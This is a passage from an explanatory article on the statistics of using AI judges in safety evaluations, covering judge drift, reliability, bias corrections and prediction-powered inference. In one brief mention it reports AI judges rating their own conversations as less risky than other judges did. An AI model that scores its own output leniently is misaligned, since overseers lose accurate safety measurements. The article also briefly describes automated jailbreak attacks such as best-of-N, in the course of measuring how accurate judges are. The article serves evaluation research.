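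To check for such changes, researchers can have the judge score a fixed set of anchor answers at regular intervals. Because the answers stay the same, any change in their average score beyond ordinary noise must come from the judge or the service that runs it. Sunkavalli had every judge score 12 fixed essays, which were not part of the analysis, at a temperature of zero at the start, partway through and at the end of data collection. All 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed, which revealed that the model was no longer available. This was an easy test of the method because such a complete failure would have been obvious without it.

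A separate analysis of the collected scores tested whether anchors can detect less obvious changes. Comparing the old and new versions on the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift required about 100 essays.

Twenty essays are enough to detect a large shift because each essay is compared with itself, which removes the differences between essays. The differences between versions had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair. With a standard deviation of 104, the standard error of the average difference is 104/√20, or about 23 points, so a shift of 133 points is more than five standard errors. A shift of 19 points is less than two standard errors even with a standard deviation of 47.

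A safety team can size its anchor set in the same way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift d at the usual 5% level, it needs roughly 7.8 × (SD/d)² answers, where SD is the standard deviation of the differences. If the SD is 1 on a 10-point harm scale and a shift of 0.3 would matter, the team needs about 90 answers. The set should include clearly dangerous and borderline answers, because a judge that has become lenient only towards dangerous answers would pass a check that used only safe ones.

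If the anchor scores shift, the simplest remedy is to rescore all the stored answers with one version of the judge. If that costs too much, the team can calibrate each version against the same human ratings. In Sunkavalli's simulation, calibrating on 100 essays removed the 133-point shift on average, although any single calibration could be off by about 13 points either way.

### The same judge on answers that are all alike

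The same raters look less reliable when the answers are all alike, as in the earlier example of well-behaved models. This effect is called range restriction.

Zhu demonstrated this with a judge whose errors were known. The test set contained short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu assembled the answers from prepared sentences and so knew which claims each one contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked every claim. For the 180 answers with usable output, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong.

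Zhu calculated a Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), a measure of internal consistency that is high when answers that meet one criterion on a checklist also tend to meet the others. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels. A perfect judge would therefore have scored 0.523, so the low value doesn't show that the judge was unreliable. It was low because Zhu had built the answers so that the presence of one claim did little to predict the presence of another.

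The near-perfect match was partly luck. If the judge's errors had been scattered at random, KR-20 would have dropped to about 0.47. But the errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which made the verdicts more consistent and raised the coefficient.

Zhu then simulated sets of answers that varied more or less in quality, while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%:

| Chance that an answer contains a given claim | Average KR-20 |
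|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0.01 |
| 40% to 60%, depending on the answer | 0.10 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.32 |
| 20% to 80% | 0.52 |
| 10% to 90% | 0.68 |

Judges with different error rates can also get similar coefficients. In the simulation, a judge with a 10% error rate got 0.451 on one set, and a judge with a 20% error rate got 0.457 on a more varied set.

KR-20 measures consistency between criteria, not between repeated ratings, but range restriction also affects the intraclass correlation and similar ratios. This makes coefficients from different studies hard to compare. Suppose study 1 reports a reliability of 0.80 for harm scores with a standard deviation of 2, and study 2 reports 0.30 for scores on the same scale with a standard deviation of 1. The error variance is the total variance times one minus the reliability, which is 4 × 0.20 = 0.80 in study 1 and 1 × 0.70 = 0.70 in study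 2. The rater in study 2 is slightly more precise, despite the much lower coefficient. Studies should report the standard deviation of the scores with every reliability figure so that readers can do this calculation. Zhu also recommends calculating the coefficient on gold labels, when a team has them, to show what a perfect judge would get on the same answers.

Range restriction is likely to become more common as chatbots become safer and more alike. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared the safety of ordinary models with that of versions whose safety training had been removed. Among the ordinary models alone, which were very similar, the judge and the model playing the user accounted for a larger share of the variation, although the tested model remained the largest factor. Similarly, when Anand kept only ten leading models, differences between chatbots fell from 4.5% to 2.8% of the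 variance in MT-Bench scores.

Suppose a chatbot is almost always safe, and the true harm scores of its answers have a standard deviation of 0.3. A judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 will have a reliability of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.25), or 0.26, on these answers. On a mixed set of answers with a true standard deviation of 2, the same judge would have a reliability of 0.94. Both figures are correct for their own set. The judge's scores are a poor guide to which of the chatbot's safe answers is safest, even though they reliably distinguish answers in the mixed set.

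Despite the low figure, the judge could still catch a dangerous answer. If its errors on dangerous answers were as small as its errors on these, an answer with a true score of 8 would stand out clearly among answers that score 1 or 2. As with kappa and rare labels, checking this requires a separate set that includes known dangerous answers, and the team should report that result alongside the first.

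## How rating error limits what a score can show

A team that knows how reliable its scores are can calculate how much rating error weakens its results. Random error, which varies unpredictably from one rating to the next, hides real effects. Systematic error, such as a judge's preference for long answers, can also make an effect appear where none exists. Collecting more answers reduces the influence of random error but makes systematic error more likely to produce a false finding.

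### The ceiling on a correlation

Suppose a team wants to know whether answers with a worse tone are also more harmful, and both scores contain rating error. If the errors have nothing to do with each other or with the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance, which measures how far two scores move together. But a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the errors make those larger. By the definition of reliability, R, the standard deviation of the true scores is √R times that of the observed scores. The formula used earlier to compare a judge with one person allowed for error in one of the two scores. With error in both, it becomes:

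observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Rating error makes the observed correlation between two scores weaker than the true one, an effect called attenuation. On average, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a reliability of 0.82 for harm and 0.28 for tone, that square root is 0.48. A perfect correlation between harm and tone would therefore appear as 0.48 on average, and a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as 0.29.

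A team can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the ceiling, but the result depends on the accuracy of the reliability estimates. If the reliability of tone could plausibly be from 0.15 to 0.40, an observed correlation of 0.29 could correspond to a true correlation between about 0.5 and 0.8.

Attenuation doesn't explain every null result. *What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to score 16,940 answers from research interviews, then tested which qualities predicted how much an answer contributed to a study's findings. Clarity had the lowest agreement among human raters (alpha 0.60) and no detectable effect, with a standardised coefficient of 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.012). Correcting for attenuation, with 0.60 as the reliability and clarity as the only predictor, would raise the top of the interval to 0.012/√0.60, or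 about 0.015. That is still negligible, so rating error is unlikely to have masked a large effect.

The formula also fails if the errors in the two scores are correlated. When a judge scores harm and tone in one call, its overall assessment of the answer may affect both scores. If harm and tone were unrelated but their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.5 × √(0.18 × 0.72) = 0.18. In Ivey and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 scored both the predictors and the outcome, so shared errors may have inflated the largest coefficient, 0.536 for relevance to the research question. Having different raters score the two qualities reduces this risk.

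### Smaller differences and larger samples

Researchers often report the difference between two models in standard deviations, so that they can compare results from different scales. Random errors average out to zero in both groups, so they don't change the expected difference in points. They do increase the standard deviation, which makes the standardised difference smaller:

observed standardised difference = true standardised difference × √R

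The number of answers needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the number needed grows by a factor of 1/R. The table assumes a true difference of 0.5 between two models and the usual 5% significance level.

| Reliability | Difference appears as | Answers per model for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 63 answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
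| 1.00 | 0.50 | 63 | 80% |
| 0.82 | 0.45 | 77 | 72% |
| 0.28 | 0.26 | 225 | 32% |

A study needs about 1.2 times as many answers at a reliability of 0.82 as it would with perfect ratings, and about 3.6 times as many at 0.28. A study that chose its sample size to detect a difference in harm could therefore miss an equally large difference in tone two times out of three.

These figures assume that rating errors are equally large for both models and independent between answers. The reliability must also be based on the spread among one model's answers, because the standardised difference uses that spread. A reliability estimated from a mix of very good and very bad models would be too high.

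The reliability figure must also account for every error that affects the comparison. In the earlier example with two judges, re-running one judge gave a reliability of 0.88, which implies that results shrink by about 6%. If the judges' differing reactions to particular answers also count as error, reliability falls to 0.63 and the expected shrinkage rises to about 21%. A team that only re-runs its judge will usually underestimate how much its results have shrunk.

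### How precise is one score?

The standard error of measurement expresses rating error in points on the scale:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − R)

In the example from the start, true harm scores have a variance of 3 and errors a variance of 1, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a reliability of 0.75. The standard error of measurement is 2 × √0.25, or 1 point. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of scores will be within 2 points of their true scores.

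Comparing two scores involves two errors, so the uncertainty is larger by a factor of √2. The smallest detectable change is the smallest gap between two single scores that is unlikely to be due to error alone:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

In this example, two ratings need to differ by about 2.8 points before the team can conclude that one reply is safer than the other. If the chatbot's reply to the user who is giving away possessions scores 6 and a revised reply scores 4, the team can't conclude from those two ratings that the revision is safer. The 2.8-point figure is an average for the whole scale. Borderline answers probably have larger rating errors than clear cases, so they may need a larger gap.

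Much smaller differences between averages can be meaningful. With 100 independent answers from each model, a difference of about 0.55 points between the averages would be statistically significant, and with 1,000, about 0.18 would be enough. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between answers. With 100 answers, a perfect rater would lower the threshold only from 0.55 to 0.48, so a team comparing averages usually gains more from adding answers than from rating the same ones again.

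### Bias that cancels and bias that doesn't

A judge that is equally lenient towards two models doesn't change the difference between their averages. But if it scores harm 1 point too low for model A and only 0.8 points too low for model B, two equally harmful models will appear to differ by 0.2 points:

observed difference = true difference + (bias for A − bias for B)

Collecting more answers reduces the random error but leaves the false difference at 0.2 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a test at the 5% level would show a significant difference about 11% of the time with 100 answers per model, 61% with 1,000 and more than 99% with 5,000.

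Differential bias can also hide a real effect. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) constructed an example in which a chatbot that gives feedback on job interviews is told to write plainly. The feedback improves by 1.5 points out of 25 but becomes shorter, and the simulated judge gives longer feedback higher scores. In 60 paired comparisons, the judge's scores differed by −0.08 points (interval −1.15 to 0.98). The judge's absolute-agreement ICC with human labels was 0.83, which would have reassured most teams.

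### Why high agreement doesn't rule out a false finding

Arawjo also ran large simulations in which the groups being compared did not differ, so every significant result was a false positive. When tests used the judge's raw scores on a rating scale, false positives were most common when agreement between the judge and humans was about 0.80 to 0.90, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa or the ICC. The false positive rate returned to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, the rate fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but it was still about 37% in one case with a kappa of 0.81.

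A calculation with yes-or-no labels shows how this can happen. Suppose two models each give safe answers half the time, and a judge mislabels 9.5% of each model's answers, which gives a kappa of 0.81. If the judge mislabels as many safe answers as unsafe ones, it rates each model safe half the time, and a significance test comparing the models keeps its 5% false positive rate. If instead every error favours model A or counts against model B, the judge rates A safe 59.5% of the time and B 40.5%. With 100 answers from each model, the test then finds a significant difference about 78% of the time. Kappa is the same in both cases because it depends on how many errors the judge makes, not on which model they favour.

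On a rating scale, random noise lowers agreement but also makes a test less likely to find a false difference between models. Suppose a judge scores model A too high by 0.15 standard deviations and model B too low by the same amount. With no other errors, its correlation with the human scores would be 0.99, and a test on 100 answers from each model would find a false difference 56% of the time. Adding enough noise to reduce the correlation to 0.70 would lower this to 32%. Within some range, then, a more precise judge produces more false positives if its bias stays the same, although agreement very close to perfect rules out a large bias.

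The false positives in Arawjo's simulations therefore depend on the assumption that the judge favours one group, and depend heavily on the assumed size of that bias. In the control condition, where the judge was noisy but unbiased, the false positive rate stayed at 5%. The simulations used shifts of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.30 standard deviations, labelled mild, moderate and severe. The table applies these shifts to a judge that makes no other errors and scores 200 answers from each of two equally safe models.

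| How much the judge favours one model | On a scale with an SD of 2 points | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 SD | 0.06 points | 6% |
| 0.07 SD | 0.14 points | 11% |
| 0.30 SD | 0.60 points | 85% |

A severe bias is plausible. In the SIM-VAIL study, models scored their own conversations 0.9 points lower for risk than other models did, on a scale from 1 to 10. But that result compares judges with each other, not with people, and few safety studies report how a judge's bias differs between the models it scores. The simulations show that high agreement can coexist with a high rate of false positives, but they don't measure how many published findings are false.

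Some of the paper's highest false-positive rates come from a deliberately harsh setup in which Arawjo used a different judge for each group, which a careful team would not do. In that setup, which used real judge scores, uncorrected tests found false differences in 57% to 97% of trials, depending on the statistical test, compared with 15% to 17% in the main simulations.

Averaging the scores of AI judges from different developers may leave a bias large enough to produce a false finding. Arawjo used the same six judges, each from a different provider, to score 860 essays on four topics by students learning English, and averaged their scores. On the subset used to check the judges, their quadratic-weighted kappa with trained human raters was 0.66. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the human scores did not (p = 0.47). The judges overrated essays about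 being busy by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the case doesn't show how often such false findings occur.

Arawjo concludes that researchers should never run statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores alone. This seems too strict for large differences. If two models differ by 3 points and no plausible bias exceeds 1 point, the judge's ranking is probably right. But the advice is sound when models differ by only a few tenths of a point, as leading models often do.

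### Judge errors that depend on the model being judged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that judges' errors vary between models in safety tests. The researchers studied attempts to make four open-weight models comply with harmful requests, either by asking directly or by using one of four kinds of automated attack. People labelled 6,642 of the outputs on a five-point scale, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers then tested four automated safety judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

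For plain requests, one judge correctly rated about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma-27-B's. The subset contained an average of about 137 outputs per combination of model and attack, so the 13-point gap is roughly twice its standard error. Schwinn and colleagues picked this example from many combinations, so it is weaker evidence than if it had been the only comparison. They also found that accuracy varied with the type of attack and the kind of harm requested.

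The near-chance accuracy was measured only on outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers had people label only these outputs to save time. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to label correctly, and left a set with a high share of outputs that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. The other judges' accuracy on a full set would probably be much higher.

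The same error rate can also bias results for some attacks more than others, because of how a study counts successes. One attack, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the outputs. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 10,000. A single plain request would almost never produce a false success, but 10,000 independent tries would produce at least one 63% of the time. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

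### Correcting a rate for known errors

For yes-or-no labels, a team can correct a rate if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of error. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. The flagged share contains correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = unsafe share × sensitivity + (1 − unsafe share) × (1 − specificity)

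Solving for the unsafe share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

unsafe share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 5% of 1,000 answers and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.77, or 2.6%, so about 26 of the 1,000 answers are unsafe. The judge flags 21 of them and 29 of the 974 safe answers, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

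*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below a threshold and too low when it is above. The threshold is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, which in this example is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.20), or 13%. The same judge would therefore make a very safe model look worse than it is and a very unsafe one look better.

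If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the observed difference between them is 0.77 times the true difference, so the judge's errors shrink a real difference but can't create one. If the error rates differ, two equally safe models can get different scores. Suppose 2.6% of each model's answers are unsafe, but the judge's specificity is lower for model B's answers, at 0.94. The judge will flag 7.9% of B's answers and 5% of A's, a difference that is statistically significant with 1,000 answers from each.

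Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from human labels, and their uncertainty can dominate the result. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the flagged share of n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ unsafe answers, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ safe answers. If people have labelled 50 unsafe and 200 safe answers, the corrected rate of 2.6% has an interval from 0% to about 6%. The uncorrected rate of 5% has an interval from about 4% to 6.5%, which is narrower but excludes the corrected rate.

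About three quarters of the variance in this example comes from the specificity, because nearly all the answers are safe and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects many of them. With 2,000 labelled safe answers, the interval would narrow to about 0.6% to 4.6%, while labelling more unsafe answers would barely narrow it. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot, such as 10 answers of each kind, and using it to decide which kind to label more of. Their recommended interval also includes small-sample adjustments that this calculation omits.

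Schwinn and colleagues' data can't be used to calculate StrongREJECT's sensitivity or specificity, because people labelled only the outputs it flagged. Those labels show how many of its flags were right, but not how many harmful outputs it missed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, also works for scores on a scale. It uses human ratings of a small subset to correct the judge's average over the full set. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

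1. The judge scores every answer.
2. The team draws answers at random, and people rate them without seeing the judge's scores.
3. The team subtracts the judge's average from the human average on the drawn answers, which gives an estimate of the judge's bias.
4. It adds this difference to the judge's average on the remaining answers.

For example, suppose a judge scores 2,000 answers and clinicians rate 100 of them. On those 100, the clinicians' average harm score is 3.7 and the judge's is 3.3. If the judge's average on the other 1,900 is 3.4, the corrected average is 3.4 + (3.7 − 3.3) = 3.8.

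The correction has its own random error, and the method includes it in the interval:

variance = Var(human score − judge score)/100 + Var(judge score)/1,900

Suppose an AI judge scores 2,000 outputs, humans rate 100 of them, and a team uses those 100 to correct the judge's average score for bias. If the judge's scores and the human ratings each have a standard deviation of 2, and the differences between them have a standard deviation of 1.2, the corrected average has a standard error of 0.13. The 100 human ratings alone would give 0.20, so adding the judge's scores reduces the error as much as collecting about 140 more human ratings. If the team treated all 2,000 adjusted scores as exact human ratings, it would calculate a standard error of 0.04, which is far too small.

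A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight, λ, that the team estimates from the data:

corrected average = human average on the subset + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the subset)

With λ = 1, this is the four-step version. If the judge's scores are useless, λ should be close to 0, and the result is then just the human average. With λ at its best value, the gain depends on the squared correlation between judge and human scores, ρ²:

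effective number of human ratings = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of answers with human ratings and N is the total number of answers. With 30 human ratings, 300 answers and ρ² = 0.4, the effective number of human ratings is 47. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Unreliable human ratings limit this gain too. With the reliability of 0.28 used earlier, even a perfect judge would have a ρ² of only 0.28, and each human rating would count as at most 1.4 ratings.

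To compare two models, the team needs human ratings of answers from both, because it has to estimate the judge's bias for each. In the interview-feedback example, Arawjo used 15 human ratings per version. The corrected difference was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32, which recovered the real improvement. For the essays, the corrected test found no significant difference between topics (p = 0.31). Over 300 random draws of the human-rated subset, 3.7% of the corrected analyses would have led to a false finding. The rate was also 3.7% with the human ratings alone, so adding the judge's scores didn't make false findings less likely. It did improve the chance of detecting real effects. In the simulations, a corrected t-test detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations 44% of the time, compared with about 17% for the human ratings alone.

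### Why the human ratings need a random draw

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average bias is the same on the human-rated answers as on the rest. Choosing the answers for human rating at random makes this true on average. Suppose a judge flags 10% of answers, scores those 2 points too high, and scores the others correctly, so that its average bias is 0.2 points. If clinicians rate only the flagged answers, the team will estimate a bias of 2 points and subtract it from every score. The corrected average will then be 1.8 points too low, nine times the original error.

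Arawjo tested how non-random selection affects the nine corrected tests. With random draws, their average false-positive rates were between 4.4% and 5.3%. With non-random draws, most averages were still close to 5%, but the rate reached 59% in the worst scenario. A stratified draw is acceptable if the team reweights the ratings.

When calculating the correction, the team also has to exclude any answers it used to improve the judge's prompt. The judge will usually make fewer errors on those answers than on new ones, so including them would make the team underestimate the judge's bias.

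Rare harms cause the same problem here as in a re-rated subset. A random draw of 30 answers may contain no unsafe ones, so the judge might agree with people on all 30 and the method would treat it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers per model to the human-rated subset, with the judge slightly too high on one and slightly too low on the other. This keeps the interval from being too narrow, but the team still needs a stratified draw to learn how the judge rates unsafe answers.

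### When corrections make things worse

The sensitivity-specificity correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe answers at the same rate. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction becomes unstable as J approaches zero. Dividing by a J of 0.1, for example, multiplies every error in the numerator by ten. On balanced data, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. The accuracies of 58% and 45% in the jailbreak study therefore correspond to J values of 0.16 and −0.10, which would make the correction worthless on outputs like those.

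A second failure comes from using one set of human labels for two models. In the earlier example, both models were 2.6% unsafe, but the judge had a specificity of 0.97 for A and 0.94 for B. If the team uses 0.97 for both, B's corrected rate is 6.4%. The correction increases the false difference between the models from 2.9 to 3.8 points because the formula divides that difference by 0.77.

Fiedler demonstrated both failures with questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, which has known correct answers. The judge, Mistral Large, marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's in maths, and 0.09 and 0.38 in biology. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

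| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Sensitivity-specificity correction, separate labels | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

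In biology, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead by 33 points with high confidence. With separate labels, the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value. An unlucky draw of labelled questions could explain the error, since PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is poor.

Maths is arguably the more worrying case because the warning signs were weak. The shared correction turned a near-tie into a significant lead for Qwen, even though the interval for the difference in J between the two models included zero, which might have led a team to consider shared labels safe. Fiedler therefore treats J and the difference in J as warnings, not as proof that a correction is safe.

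Lee and colleagues defend the sensitivity-specificity correction because it works even if the labelled set and the test set contain different shares of correct answers, whereas prediction-powered inference can then be biased. This helps with rare harms, because a team can label extra unsafe answers without weighting them. But the correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. Exam questions differ from safety ratings, but the jailbreak study also suggests that a judge's errors vary with the model, the attack and the type of harm. For comparing models, PPI++ with randomly drawn human ratings for each model therefore seems the safer default. If J is near zero, even PPI++ adds little to the human ratings, and the team would do better to have people rate more answers or to make a weaker claim.

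## Why secondary outcomes need their own reliability estimates

A reliability coefficient for one outcome doesn't show how reliably raters score another. Yet some studies report a single coefficient, for the primary outcome or for all outcomes pooled, and draw conclusions about each outcome separately. Prediction-powered inference also corrects only one outcome at a time. A team that has clinicians rate 100 answers for harm can use those ratings to correct an automated judge's harm scores, but the ratings don't reveal the judge's errors on tone.

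The case for estimating reliability outcome by outcome runs as follows:

1. Reliability describes a scale as particular raters use it on a particular set of answers. It isn't a trait of the raters.
2. Teams usually build the rubric and the raters' training around the primary outcome.
3. Secondary outcomes are numerous, and many of them concern rarer behaviour or have vaguer definitions.
4. A good coefficient for the primary outcome therefore can't show that the secondary outcomes are reliable.

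In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) had the same four psychology students rate the same chatbot replies on several scales. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for the primary scale and 0.27 for the least reliable of the others. On the primary scale, alpha was 0.84 for one model's replies but below zero for four other models' replies. Alpha was low for those four even though the students agreed about them most, because almost every reply got the lowest rating and there were no real differences to detect.

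The claim about training is the least well documented, but secondary outcomes would need their own reliability estimates even without it, because raters with equal training on every scale could still find one harder to apply. Some secondary outcomes may also be more reliable than the primary one, since it is easier to judge whether an answer names a crisis line than how harmful the answer is overall. A team therefore can't assume that a secondary outcome's reliability is either low or high.

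The primary outcome's reliability coefficient can help explain poor agreement on a secondary outcome. If raters agree well about harm, they probably read the answers carefully, so poor agreement about tone more likely comes from the tone scale or from answers that barely differ in tone.

### Null and positive results from an unreliable outcome

Suppose a study finds no difference in tone between two chatbots. If its tone ratings had the reliability of 0.28 used earlier, the study could easily have missed a real difference. A confidence interval in scale points helps because it includes random rating error, and a narrow one can rule out a large difference in scores. But raters who don't know what "tone" means and give nearly every answer a 4 will also produce a narrow interval around zero. To interpret the null result, readers need evidence that the raters could tell good tone from bad.

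A positive result may seem safer. Random error hides differences, so one that shows up despite the error looks all the more convincing. However, an unreliable outcome produces fewer true findings and just as many false ones. Imagine 100 secondary outcomes, of which 20 truly differ between two models by half a standard deviation and 80 don't differ at all. Each test uses 63 answers per model and the 5% level:

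| Reliability | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 14 | 4 | 22% |
| 0.28 | 6 | 4 | 38% |

The true findings are also exaggerated. At a reliability of 0.28, the true difference of 0.50 shrinks to 0.26 on average, but a result must reach about 0.35 to be significant. If the team corrects a significant result for rating error, it will estimate a true difference of at least 0.66.

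Testing many outcomes makes both problems worse. The Bonferroni correction limits false findings by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With eight outcomes, though, it cuts the chance of detecting a true difference at a reliability of 0.28 from 32% to 11%. It is also stricter than necessary when outcomes overlap, as rubric dimensions do. The Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for correlation between tests, performed well in Arawjo's simulations with at least 30 items. Those simulations compared several systems on one outcome, but scores on several dimensions of the same answers are correlated too.

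### Four raters and eight outcomes

Sterna and colleagues sent the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, to 15 language models. The messages came from an invented user who is stressed and short of sleep at first and ends up convinced that the chatbot is a secret ally against a conspiracy. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation at the last message, which left 449 replies, or "model-days".

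The primary scale, recognition stage, runs from 1 (the model treats the user's fears as ordinary questions about technology) to 4 (it consistently treats them as a mental health problem). The students also rated how confidently the model stated its interpretation and how much it used each of five kinds of intervention. They flagged replies that told the user to stop talking to the chatbot and see a professional.

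| Outcome | Alpha | ICC, one rater | ICC, mean of four | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition stage | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.95 | Primary |
| Education | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.87 | Analysed |
| Recommendation | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.85 | Analysed |
| Psychological interpretation | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.81 | Analysed |
| Confidence | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.66 | Declared unusable |
| Emotional support | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.70 | Declared unusable |
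| Psychoeducation | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.61 | Declared unusable |
| Flag, first round | 0.17 | – | – | Redefined |

The wording of the scales may explain part of the pattern. Each recognition stage has its own description, whereas the interventions share a scale of "absent", "rare" and "frequent". The definitions explain what emotional support is but not how much counts as frequent. One student's average for emotional support was 2.09, while the other three averaged between 1.49 and 1.62.

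The two ICC columns differ because one gives the reliability of a single rater and the other that of four raters averaged. For emotional support, the Spearman-Brown formula converts the single-rater value into the four-rater one: (4 × 0.365) / (1 + 3 × 0.365) = 0.70. The students were no more consistent than the alpha of 0.35 suggests, but averaging four ratings cancels much of their error. The coefficient should match the score used in the analysis. Sterna and colleagues analysed the median of the four ratings, so the four-rater ICC is closer, although it strictly applies to the mean. A later study with one student per reply would need the single-rater value.

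The same principle applies to scores derived from the ratings. Sterna and colleagues worked out the first day on which each model recognised a clinical problem. The single-rater ICC was 0.84 for that day and 0.92 for the first day of stable recognition. The students sometimes disagreed about single replies but mostly agreed on when a model had changed its approach.

The paper gives no cut-off for "usable", but the line fell somewhere between an alpha of 0.36 and one of 0.49. Either of two other defensible rules would have changed which scales the paper analysed. Every secondary scale, including the three that the paper analyses, would have failed the social scientists' convention of an alpha of at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions, while every scale would have passed a cut-off of 0.60 for the four-rater ICC.

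### Unusable scales that come back

Sterna and colleagues write that the three unusable scales "are not analyzed further". But two of them, emotional support and psychoeducation, appear in a figure, where the caption labels them "indicative only", and in a table comparing the models. Emotional support is also part of the paper's main argument that GPT-5.1 recognised the crisis but went on acting as the user's helper. In replies with a stable clinical framing, the two GPT-5.1 models averaged 2.45 and 2.71 for emotional support, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 1.1.

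The paper acknowledges the low alpha but reasonably argues that a gap of more than one point on a three-point scale is still meaningful. Random error is an unlikely explanation because each average covers between 7 and 26 replies, and a generous student can't have caused the gap because every student rated every model. The gap could still depend on how some of the students understood "support". Publishing each student's average for each model would show whether it does. If all four students put GPT-5.1 far above the two Claude models, the contrast would hold despite the low alpha.

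The evidence for other differences in the same table is much weaker. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 2.40 for emotional support and Claude Haiku 3.5 averaged 2.00, but the second figure is based on only four replies. The label "indicative" applies to both this comparison and the GPT-5.1 contrast, so it doesn't help readers tell which is better supported. The paper also reports, without repeating the warning, that emotional support rose over the month in the models that never recognised the problem.

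Instead of the confidence scale, Sterna and colleagues report an automatic measure they had also built, which counts words expressing certainty ("clearly") or doubt ("perhaps"). It always gives the same text the same score, so it has no rater error, but they acknowledge that without a reliable human scale they have nothing to check it against.

### A flag that the raters read in different ways

The four students flagged 6%, 15%, 16% and 38% of replies. According to Sterna and colleagues, some students counted any advice to see a professional, although the definition also required the model to recommend ending the conversation. The definition also limited flags to the first such reply from each model, which would allow at most 15 flags, or 3% of replies, but every student exceeded that limit.

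Sterna and colleagues kept the outcome but split it into two levels. Level A is any recommendation of professional help, and Level B is an explicit recommendation to limit or stop using the chatbot. One adjudicator re-coded all the flagged replies. Before the adjudicator started, the team drew 43 of these replies at random with a fixed seed, and a second coder coded them independently. The paper calls this a 20% subsample, apparently meaning 20% of the flagged replies, because 20% of all 449 would be 90.

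| | Both yes | Adjudicator only | Second coder only | Both no | Agreement (95% interval) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | 17 | 7 | 0 | 19 | 84% (70% to 92%) | 0.68 |
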